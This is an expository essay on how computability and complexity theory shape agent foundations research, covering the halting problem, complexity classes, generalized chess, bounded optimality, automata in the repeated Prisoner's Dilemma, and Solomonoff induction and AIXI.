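# Computability and Complexity Theory as Guides for Agent Foundations

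## What computability theory and complexity theory each say about an agent

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). It seeks a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that reason, decide and act toward goals. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists some of the field's questions in their current form. What are an agent's goals and beliefs, and how much of them can an observer recover from its behaviour? When will two programs that can read each other's source code cooperate? How should a reasoner assign something like probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved? Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess engine has rather more of it than a thermostat, which has a little.

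Such agents compute, and computer science has two theories of computation. Computability theory, which began with Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s, is the study of which problems a program can solve with unlimited time and memory. Complexity theory, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of how the time, memory or communication needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Early work in agent foundations took most of its problems from computability theory. Whether complexity theory would have been more useful is disputed, and judging that dispute requires the basic concepts of both.

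### Programs without limits

A program is a finite list of instructions that can be written as a string of symbols, so one program can take the text of another as input. A problem is computable if some program stops on every input with the right answer, however long that takes. Turing showed in 1936 that some precisely defined problems are not computable. His best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

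Suppose some program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs H to find out whether that program stops on its own text, and does the opposite: D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about it is wrong, so no such H exists. This matters for agents because an agent in a world with other agents has to predict what programs will do, and one of those programs, perhaps even a copy of the agent, may do the opposite of what the agent predicts.

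Logicians also asked what would follow if the halting problem were solvable. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some chosen kind in a single step. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can determine whether any ordinary program stops, but not whether any given machine with that same oracle stops, because the argument with D also applies to these machines, and to machines with each stronger oracle in turn.

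Some uncomputable problems still allow partial success. The halting problem is semicomputable because you can run the program and will eventually find out if it stops, but if it never stops you will wait forever. A number is semicomputable from below if a program can print rising estimates that converge on it, without ever showing how far they still have to go. Limit computability is a weaker requirement. A program's guesses must eventually settle on the right answer, but there may be no way to know when they have. For example, a program can guess whether exactly one of two other programs stops by running both side by side. It starts with "no", changes to "yes" when one stops, and returns to "no" if the other stops too. The guess changes at most twice before settling on the right answer, but while either program is still running you can't rule out another change. The limit computable problems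 are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can solve. Deciding whether a program stops on *every* input is harder still and is not limit computable.

Calling an agent's choice "approximable" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. If the choice is only limit computable, there may never be a point when the agent's owner can safely act on the current guess.

### Programs with a budget

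*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes how complexity theory arose. As computers spread from the 1960s on, almost every problem people wanted to solve turned out to be computable, and the main question became which problems a machine could solve efficiently.

Complexity theorists study how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, n. They call an algorithm efficient if some fixed power of n bounds its running time (polynomial time), and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. This distinction is crude, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps does not, though the second would be far faster in practice. Aaronson defends the convention by arguing that such cases rarely turn up. The convention is also robust, because a polynomial-time program that calls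 polynomial-time subroutines still runs in polynomial time, and it makes no difference whether the machine has one memory tape or two.

P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. Sudoku is the usual example. Nearly all complexity theorists believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

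A 1956 letter from Gödel to John von Neumann shows how the two theories differ. David Hilbert had hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide every mathematical statement, but work in the 1930s had shown that none exists. Gödel asked about a narrower problem, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is computable, since a machine can check all 2ⁿ strings, but for n = 1000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the machine finished. Gödel wrote that if a machine could solve the problem in time proportional to n or n², it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions. Hilbert's problem would still be unsolvable, but that would hardly matter in practice.

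PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains all of NP and probably much more, because a machine can reuse memory but not time. The typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether a player can force a win in a game. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) describes a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The first player tries to make the whole formula true, and the second tries to make it false. The problem is to decide whether the first player has a strategy that wins against every reply. An agent that plans against an adversary faces the same kind of problem.

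Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B translates each instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B would yield a fast method for A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and everything else in the class reduces to it. Most claims of hardness are relative in this way, but a few are absolute. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that machines with more time can solve more problems. Aaronson describes the proof as a scaled-down version of Turing's, in which a machine that could predict its own output early enough could then print something else, a contradiction. It follows that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

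These classes all measure difficulty in the worst case. A few hard inputs are enough to make a problem count as hard, even if some algorithm quickly solves nearly every input anyone encounters. Average-case complexity instead measures difficulty under a probability distribution over inputs, and modern cryptography relies on problems that are hard in this sense. But someone has to choose the distribution, and Aaronson concedes that it is hard to explain which instances "normally arise in practice".

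### Chess

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine lists every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game. There are finitely many because of the fifty-move rule, which makes the game a draw after a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backward from the final positions, marking each earlier position as a win, a draw or a loss. This procedure eventually stops and gives a correct move, so perfect chess is computable, which is all we can learn about it from computability theory.

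Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move (the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶). He also estimated that a "dictionary" listing the right move for every position would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

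The larger number, 10¹²⁰, counts lines of play, and many lines pass through the same position. A program that stored one verdict per position would have to work out some 10⁴³ verdicts, which would still take about 3 × 10²⁹ years at Shannon's speed. A huge tree also doesn't prove that a game is hard, so chess might have a simple rule for judging positions. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has more possible moves than chess at moderate sizes but has a very easy winning strategy. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position.

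Complexity theory cannot exclude such a rule for the ordinary chessboard. With perfect play, the starting position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. If three programs each print a different one of those answers, one of them solves the problem in a single step. Nobody knows which, but the definitions only require that a fast program exist. Choosing perfect moves from any position on the board also counts as fast under these definitions. Aaronson estimates that perfect play takes about 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and therefore trivially polynomial.

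So theorists study chess on larger boards. In 1981, Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that a generalized version of chess is EXPTIME-complete. As the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes it, the board is n-by-n, each side has one king, the number of other pieces grows with n, and the task is to decide who wins from an arbitrary position. The problem is in EXPTIME because brute-force search solves it in exponential time. To prove hardness, they started from a game played on logical formulas, which earlier work had shown to be EXPTIME-hard, and built chess positions that simulate it. According to *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022), the exits open to White's queens represent the values of the variables, and White can force mate exactly when the first player of the formula game can force a win. Since P is strictly smaller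 than EXPTIME, no polynomial-time program plays this game perfectly, whether or not P equals NP. Hardness proofs of this kind are closely related to Turing's argument. For example, the lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) prove a chess-like game exponentially hard by reduction from a "Halting Game".

The result depends on how one enlarges the game, and Bläser and Czerner collect the variants. If the rules declare a draw after polynomially many moves without progress, n-by-n chess is only PSPACE-complete, because a search has to store only the line it is currently exploring. Without such a rule it is EXPTIME-complete. If the rules forbid any position to recur, it becomes EXPSPACE-complete (it needs exponential memory), because the legality of a move then depends on the game's whole history. The 8-by-8 board does not settle which version is the natural one. *Chess God's number grows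 exponentially* (2014) rejects one version, in which the game stops after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, as "rather artificial", since the actual rules let the players continue if neither wants the draw. Similarly, anyone who calls an agent's task intractable has chosen a family of tasks to place it in, and a different family might give a different answer.

Computability theory thus ignores the time and memory a computation needs, and complexity theory ignores the particular board, constant factors and, in its usual form, the positions that players actually reach. Chess programmers cared about what these theories leave out. Shannon dismissed perfect play as impractical and merely legal play as trivial, and aimed at skilful play. His program would search a few moves deep, score the resulting positions with a rough formula (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight,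 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns), and choose the move with the best score against the opponent's best replies. Programs descended from that plan later beat the best human players at chess, which is trivial in computability theory and, when generalised to larger boards, intractable in complexity theory. The plan kept the basic structure of exhaustive search, which is why alignment researchers later cited Shannon to defend starting from unlimited computing power.

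### The lookup table

In his essay, Aaronson complains that philosophers absorbed the work of Gödel and Turing but took little notice of complexity theory, which may prove more relevant than computability theory. He suspects that the mathematics scared outsiders away, that the conversation between logicians and philosophers ended with the Second World War, and that complexity theorists failed to explain what their field had to offer.

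One of Aaronson's examples is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. John Lucas and Roger Penrose had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can do everything a human mathematician can. Aaronson replies that computability theory cannot show that it is impossible for a program to pass the test. People judge one another to be conscious after a short exchange, which a generous estimate puts at 10²⁰ bits. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a human's next remark beside each. The table is finite, so a program could pass the test by looking up its answers. It would have roughly 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries and would not fit into the observable universe, but computability theory does not take size into account. Shannon's chess dictionary is a smaller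 table of the same kind.

Someone who still holds that no machine could pass the test must therefore make a claim about resources, such as that any program that passes needs time, memory or length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson thinks this claim is at least not trivially false, but sees little hope of proving it when even P ≠ NP is out of reach. He acknowledges that complexity theory is about growth, while 10²⁰ is a fixed number. He answers that human conversation is finite by nature, and that to the extent the test can be extended to length n, he is interested in the rate of growth.

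The table also affects what we can infer when a program passes the test. John Searle argued that a program could pass without understanding anything. His critics replied that this is plausible for a giant table but much less so for a compact program, which could hardly produce the same answers without some representation of concepts and some ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but does not commit to it. A theory of agents cannot leave the question open, because a definition that refers only to which actions follow which observations does not distinguish the table from the compact program. To distinguish them, the definition has to mention resources or internal structure.

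The case for complexity theory is not conclusive. Aaronson himself says the theory tends to be unhelpful when the question is only whether one fact determines another, regardless of how long the chain of inference is. A researcher who wants to define the best action, and leaves for later how to find it, may fairly claim to be asking that kind of question.

### Guiding analogies

A young field often takes an established theory as the model for its own problems and results. The choice of theory determines how researchers idealise the agent, and therefore what they count as an obstacle or a solution. Consider an agent whose reward depends on what some other program does. A researcher guided by computability theory gives the agent unlimited time. The obstacle is then self-reference, since the other program may be predicting the agent in turn. A consistent definition of the right choice counts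 as a solution, even if carrying it out takes a halting oracle or guesses that settle only in the limit. A researcher guided by complexity theory gives the agent a computing budget that grows polynomially with the size of the task. The obstacle is then that the other program may have a larger budget, or that predicting it may be as hard as n-by-n chess. A solution is an algorithm that provably works within the agent's budget, or a protocol such as an interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a strong, untrusted prover.

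## Rationality on limited machines, 1955 to 1997

Economists and AI researchers worked on a theory of limited agents decades before agent foundations began. They started from the textbook rational agent, who calculates the expected utility of every available action (the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability and summed) and takes the action with the highest total. The economist Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He wanted to replace this "global rationality" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. The term "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

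Simon treated an agent's limits as part of the problem it faces. An animal's computing capacity restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does, so some of what theorists call "the environment" may lie inside the animal's body. The rational choice for one organism may therefore be wrong for another with the same aims but different limits.

Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might decide that any price of $15,000 or more will do, which makes $15,000 the seller's aspiration level. The seller then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stops after finding one. Simon defended treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory by pointing out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

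Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions in chess. Eight moves by each player give about 10²⁴ legal continuations, which agrees with Shannon's figure of 10³ for each pair of moves. Simon looked for a line that led to a clearly won position, then checked the opponent's replies to it, and examined fewer than 100 continuations. This was a rough trial by one person, and he noted that the saving depends on enough of the won positions in chess being recognisable as won.

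A fixed aspiration level also lets the agent stop searching without estimating what resources more search would use. But someone has to set the level. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian thought Simon's work was useful for describing real people and firms, but found no general method in it for designing an agent. Researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems, while keeping the rest of the agent's design fixed.

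### Computation as an action with a cost

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". One of his applications was chess, where each position a program examines uses up time on the clock. A type II player would examine exactly the positions that lead to the best choice of move within the time allowed.

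Eric Horvitz, who worked on medical decision systems at Stanford, developed this idea in the 1980s. Such systems often store knowledge as a network of probabilities linking diseases to symptoms, and calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard in the worst case (at least as hard as every problem in NP). In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he argued that under time pressure an approximation can have a higher expected value than the exact calculation.

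Horvitz's example is a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe. A program estimates the probability that the patient has a certain condition, to decide whether to give a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise the longer the program runs, but the patient gets worse in the meantime. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one toward zero as time passes. The product rises at first and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak.

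Suppose the value of the estimate after t minutes is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, and that delay multiplies it by e^(−t/2). The product peaks after about 1.1 minutes, when the estimate is two thirds as good as a complete answer. If the patient's condition becomes critical and the factor changes to e^(−2t), the program should stop after 0.4 minutes, with an answer a third as good as the complete one. Greater urgency can also change which method is best. In Horvitz's example, random sampling is better when there is time, and a cruder method that drops some of the network's links is better when there is little. Horvitz drew his curves by hand to illustrate the reasoning and did not measure them on a working system.

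Horvitz was also dissatisfied with complexity theory. Complexity theorists measure how long an algorithm takes to finish, which makes sense if an incomplete answer has no value, but a doctor can use a rough probability. Horvitz therefore wanted algorithms that steadily improve their answer as they run, and an analysis of how good the answer is when time runs out. NP-hardness implied only that he needed approximations, so he used decision theory to choose among them.

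The general tool from this work is the expected value of computation, which Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman defined and applied to a medical problem in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989). It is the expected value of acting after the computation, minus the value of acting now, minus the value of the time and other resources the computation uses. Suppose an agent values action X at 10 and estimates action Y at 8. A computation would reveal Y's true value, which is 14 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75. Three times out of four, the agent will still choose X and gain nothing. Otherwise it will switch to Y and gain 4. The expected gain is 1, so the computation is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.

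Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the same approach in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and the book *Do the Right Thing*. Metareasoning means reasoning about which reasoning to do. Liu's summary of part of the book, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), lists two cases in which a computation is not worthwhile: when the time it takes outweighs the gain, and when it cannot change the choice. If Y's value could not exceed 10, the agent should skip the computation even if it would take almost no time.

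Deciding what to compute is itself a computation. The agent needed the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 to decide whether to examine Y, and working them out takes time too. To decide rationally whether to work them out, it would have to estimate the value of the estimate, and so on without end. Horvitz acknowledged this "infinite analytical regress" in a footnote, and wrote that designers would have to stop it by limiting the effort spent on metareasoning, guided by experience or a rule of thumb. Russell and Wefald had a method for working out parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a running program could estimate the effect of each computation with little extra work. Russell and Subramanian later called such methods useful approximations, but saw no reason to think them optimal in any sense.

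### Choosing the program instead of the action

Russell and Subramanian blamed the regress on what their predecessors had chosen to optimise. Good and Simon seemed to be looking for the best deliberation for each decision, and finding it is often harder than making the decision. But a designer chooses only a program, which then produces all of the agent's deliberations and actions. So Russell and Subramanian asked which program is best for a given machine.

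Let M be a machine and **E** a class of environments, each with a probability. For a program l, let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens when l runs on M in an environment drawn from **E**. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain any representation of it. The bounded-optimal program is then

argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run.

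Perfect rationality has a similar definition, except that the maximum is over all functions from observations to actions, including those that no program on M could carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible for M if some program on M produces each action when it is due. Feasibility is stricter than computability, which sets no deadline. For example, a program that searches chess to the end computes perfect play, but under tournament rules it would run out of time before making its first move.

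They used "calculative rationality" for the weaker property of eventually returning the action that would have been right when the computation began. In their view, most AI research had aimed for this, encouraged by John McCarthy's advice to work out what a system could do in principle before making it practical. They doubted that the field would have taken this course if it had begun after theorists discovered how many problems are intractable. They also suspected that calculatively rational designs are poor starting points for building good limited agents, but admitted they could not prove it. Alignment researchers later argued over much the same question.

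Since M can hold only finitely many programs, a best one always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. The definition gives no method for finding it, but it does end the regress inside the agent, because the agent just runs the program. If some metareasoning is worth the time it takes, the best program includes it. The designer still has to search for that program, but does so beforehand, and the definition does not count the search time against the agent.

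To show that such programs can be found, Russell and Subramanian considered a simple agent in a simple world. The agent faces a series of separate decisions. It has a stock of procedures whose running time and quality are known, where quality is the expected reward from following a procedure's recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When a signal marks the deadline, the agent follows the best recommendation it has so far.

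If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by c, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time. Now suppose the deadline is uncertain, and comes after either 2 seconds or 6 with equal probability. Procedure A has quality 0.7 and takes 1 second, while procedure B has quality 0.9 and takes 4 seconds.

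| Program | Deadline at 2 s | Deadline at 6 s | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A, then B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

Running A first delays B by a second, but B still finishes before the later deadline, and the agent can act on A's result if the deadline comes early. This earns 0.80 on average, which is the most an agent could earn even if it knew each deadline in advance. The best program depends on the machine, however. On a machine 2.2 times as fast, B takes about 1.8 seconds and always finishes in time if it runs alone, earning 0.90. Running A first delays B past the early deadline, so running both still earns only 0.80. Someone who studied only the faster machine might reasonably have discarded A, which is needed on the slower one.

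Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best list in which the procedures run in order of increasing quality. They also gave an algorithm that finds a best list in time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time.

They tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin, and it must finish, or reject the letter, before the next one arrives. Letters arrive at random intervals. The designer can choose from 40 neural networks that take between 1 and 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. The best list of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the list scored about 7% higher with no extra hardware.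 When the researchers made the arrival times more variable, the list performed as well as before and its lead grew. At slower arrival rates, the list's advantage comes mainly from rejecting fewer letters, because a quick network has usually finished before the next letter arrives.

The 7% gain depends on the accuracy curve, which the researchers assumed. The proof of optimality doesn't depend on the curve, but it covers only programs of this form. A different kind of sorter might do better, for example one that reuses the first network's partial results in the second.

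### A faster machine and an unknown deadline

A slightly faster processor can change which program is exactly optimal. Complexity theorists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian borrowed the idea. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that the program, running on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The worst-case version compares programs by their worst results at each level of environment complexity above some threshold. The average-case version compares their expected rewards over the whole class of environments.

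Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of allowing more time, because extra time can change the problem when there are deadlines. For ordinary problems, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, their worst-case definition coincides with the usual notion of an optimal algorithm. This part of complexity theory therefore becomes a special case of the theory of limited agents. The definition sets no limit on the speedup factor k, so a program that wastes 999 of every 1,000 steps can still qualify. Russell and Subramanian said they would be satisfied unless k were enormous.

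The looser definition allowed them to build a program for deadlines whose distribution the designer doesn't know. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, until the signal comes. If the signal comes at time t, the next power of two above t is at most 2t, and the program designed for that deadline is at least as good as any that could have finished by t. Running the series through the end of that program takes less than twice its deadline, and so less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore completes the series by time t.

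In their own example, the three procedures have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The series runs no procedure for the 1-second deadline, the first procedure for the 2-second deadline, the first again for the 4-second deadline, and the third for the 8-second deadline. On the faster machine, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the designer knows that the deadline is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, an optimal program on the original machine runs the first procedure and then the second, reaching quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds.

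In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on a machine four times as fast beat the program designed for each arrival pattern on the original machine. The comparison is not quite fair, because a designer who knew the pattern could also use the faster machine. The construction puts an upper limit on the extra speed needed to make up for not knowing the deadline. It also needs a signal that the deadline has arrived. If there is no deadline and the answer instead loses value with each second, the program has to be told how good an answer to accept. Russell and Subramanian call this setting an "aspiration level", as Simon had.

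### A limit that changes the answer

In all these cases a limited agent does roughly what an unlimited one would do, but less well. In game theory, a limit can change what a rational player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

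If the two players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Then nothing they do in round 99 can change round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone), players with no computational limits defect in all 100 rounds. People in experiments often cooperate for at least part of the game.

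In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman published *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, in which the players are finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states, called its size, which limits its memory. Its current state determines its next move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state.

A simple case shows why memory matters. An automaton with two states can cooperate until its opponent defects, and then defect forever. Two such automata each earn 300 points over 100 rounds. A player facing one of them could earn 302 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. But the first 99 rounds all look alike, so an automaton has to count them to defect only in round 100, which takes 100 states. With only 99 states, the latest it can start defecting is round 99, which earns 98 × 3 +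 5 + 1 = 300, the same as cooperating throughout. So if both players have fewer than 100 states, neither can gain by departing from cooperation.

Neyman's theorem is much stronger because it also covers automata with far more states than there are rounds. He gives the exact statement in a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1997). For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and the size of each automaton lies between the kth root of T and the kth power of T, the game has an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. The larger automata in this range could easily count the rounds, so an equilibrium has to keep their memory occupied, for instance by requiring both to remember a long, unpredictable opening exchange of moves. Once the automata are exponentially large in T, the limit on their size has no effect and constant defection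 returns.

So the distinction between polynomial and exponential bounds, which separates efficient from inefficient algorithms, also separates two answers about how rational players behave. Neyman also reports a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath on players whose automata differ in size. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose automaton is exponentially larger than the opponent's can eventually predict the opponent and win every round. If the size difference is less than exponential, the larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run, because the smaller one can repeat a random sequence too long for the larger to identify. A weak agent can thus protect itself against a considerably stronger one, at least in this game.

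Neyman's result is limited in two ways. First, small automata can cooperate in equilibrium, but they need not. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) proves a more general theorem: under similar limits, the equilibrium payoffs come to include every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what that player can secure alone. This range includes the payoff from constant defection. Second, the players are limited only in memory, and only during the game. They choose their automata beforehand with perfect rationality, and the model ignores the computation needed to find the best one. Russell and Subramanian, who saw the theorem as similar to their own work, likewise ignored the computation their designer would need.

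### Simple agents in simple worlds

By the mid-1990s, researchers had a precise definition of the best limited agent, some proofs, and an example in which limits changed the answer, but they had no way to build such agents for complicated environments. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they had exhibited "only very simple agents" and expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a richer set of programs. Their mail sorter handles each letter as a separate problem, and nothing it does affects later letters. They proved that a designer who learns the procedures and their qualities from experience can come close to the best list, but in that proof the learning happens outside the agent. An agent that learns while it acts may change the situations it meets later, and they wrote that little was known about learning under those conditions.

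Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who in 2006 defended bounded optimality as the right goal for agent design, described two remaining obstacles. First, the definition requires a set of problems the agent can expect to face, and nobody had a criterion for choosing it. The same kind of choice decides whether enlarged chess is PSPACE-complete or EXPTIME-complete. Second, designing the best agent is intractable even when the set of problems is fixed, so Russell and Subramanian had moved the difficulty from the agent to its designer. Cognitive scientists later used the definition to explain human behaviour, where evolution and learning have already done some of the designing. The general theory of an agent that learns in any computable environment came instead from AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined without any limit on computation.

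## Solomonoff induction and AIXI, 1964 to 2015

AIXI combines planning with a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method predicts how a string of data will continue, assuming only that the source of the data is computable. It uses every program that reproduces the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight.

### Predicting with every program

Take a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any program. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves its weight. Solomonoff's prior probability for the data x is

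M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

M(x) is also the probability that U's output begins with x when coin flips supply the bits of its program. After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program alternates forever, and a 15-bit program prints only ones from here on. The first has 32 times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives the next bit a 97% chance of being 0. If a 1 appears, the predictor discards the first program.

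The method has a provable limit on its prediction errors, which is easiest to derive when there is no randomness. Suppose a program of K bits produces the whole sequence. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, it gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the value of M for the data seen so far falls by at least half. But M can never fall below 2^(−K), because this program always contributes that much. The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes, even on an infinite sequence.

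If the source is random, the goal is to predict the source's own probabilities. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives Solomonoff's bound for this case. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of the source μ. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time steps, total at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), plus a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the first term is about 347. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. The choice of universal machine U makes little difference, since switching to another lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two.

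The bound is about the amount of data, not computing time, so a predictor that spent 10¹⁰⁰ years on each bit would satisfy it just as well as one that took a second.

### From prediction to action

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of the problem of AI. He began by observing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but people still would not know how to build a machine that drives a car, because nobody had stated precisely what problem such a machine has to solve.

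In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of cycles, m.

Hutter builds AIXI in three steps. If the agent knows the program that runs its environment, it can try out every possible course of action on that program and take the best. If it knows only a probability for each possible environment, it maximises expected reward. If it does not know the probabilities either, it uses Solomonoff's weights, giving each environment program q that fits its history the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). In cycle t, AIXI therefore chooses

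aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, outputs the past observations and rewards followed by one possible future. The other sums run over these possible futures, and each "max" means that the agent will choose its best action in that cycle.

Suppose an agent can pull lever A, which always gives a reward of 1, or lever B. One program that fits the agent's history makes B give nothing, and another, two bits longer, makes it give 3. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the agent assigns probability 0.8 to B giving nothing. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so the agent pulls A. With three cycles left, pulling A each time earns 3. Trying B first earns 9 with probability 0.2, and otherwise earns nothing once and then 1 twice, for an average of 3.4, so the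 agent tries B. The formula has no separate rule for exploring, but an agent that plans far enough ahead explores whenever it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by exploring.

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He said he expected it to be universally optimal, but he proved only weaker properties.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

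Solomonoff's prior M is semicomputable from below. A machine can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to its estimate once the output matches the data, so the estimate only rises. The prediction M(x1)/M(x) is a ratio of two such quantities, and its estimate can rise or fall, so the prediction is only limit computable.

AIXI is not computable either, whichever universal machine defines it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with an environment that works like Turing's program D. If AIXI were computable, an environment could run a copy of it. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. Since the environment is computable, AIXI gives it some positive weight w. AIXI does what its copy does, so it keeps getting a reward of 0 and learns to expect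 this, and its expected reward eventually falls below w. But deviating has an expected reward of at least w, because this environment would then give the full reward in every later cycle. AIXI would therefore not be choosing the action with the highest expected reward, which contradicts its definition.

Leike and Hutter also worked out how strong an oracle each version of AIXI requires. In the table below, a second-level oracle decides whether machines with an ordinary halting oracle halt, and a third-level oracle does the same for machines with a second-level oracle. The last column is for an agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

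| Agent | Enough for an exactly optimal choice | Enough for a choice within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computation | Ordinary computation |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Second-level oracle | Limit computation |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | Third-level oracle | Second-level oracle |
| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | Second-level oracle | Limit computation |

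Exact optimality is hard because of ties. If one action is better than another, sufficiently accurate estimates of their values will eventually show it, but if the two are equal, the estimates may keep switching order forever. Accepting any action whose value is within a set margin of the best avoids this problem.

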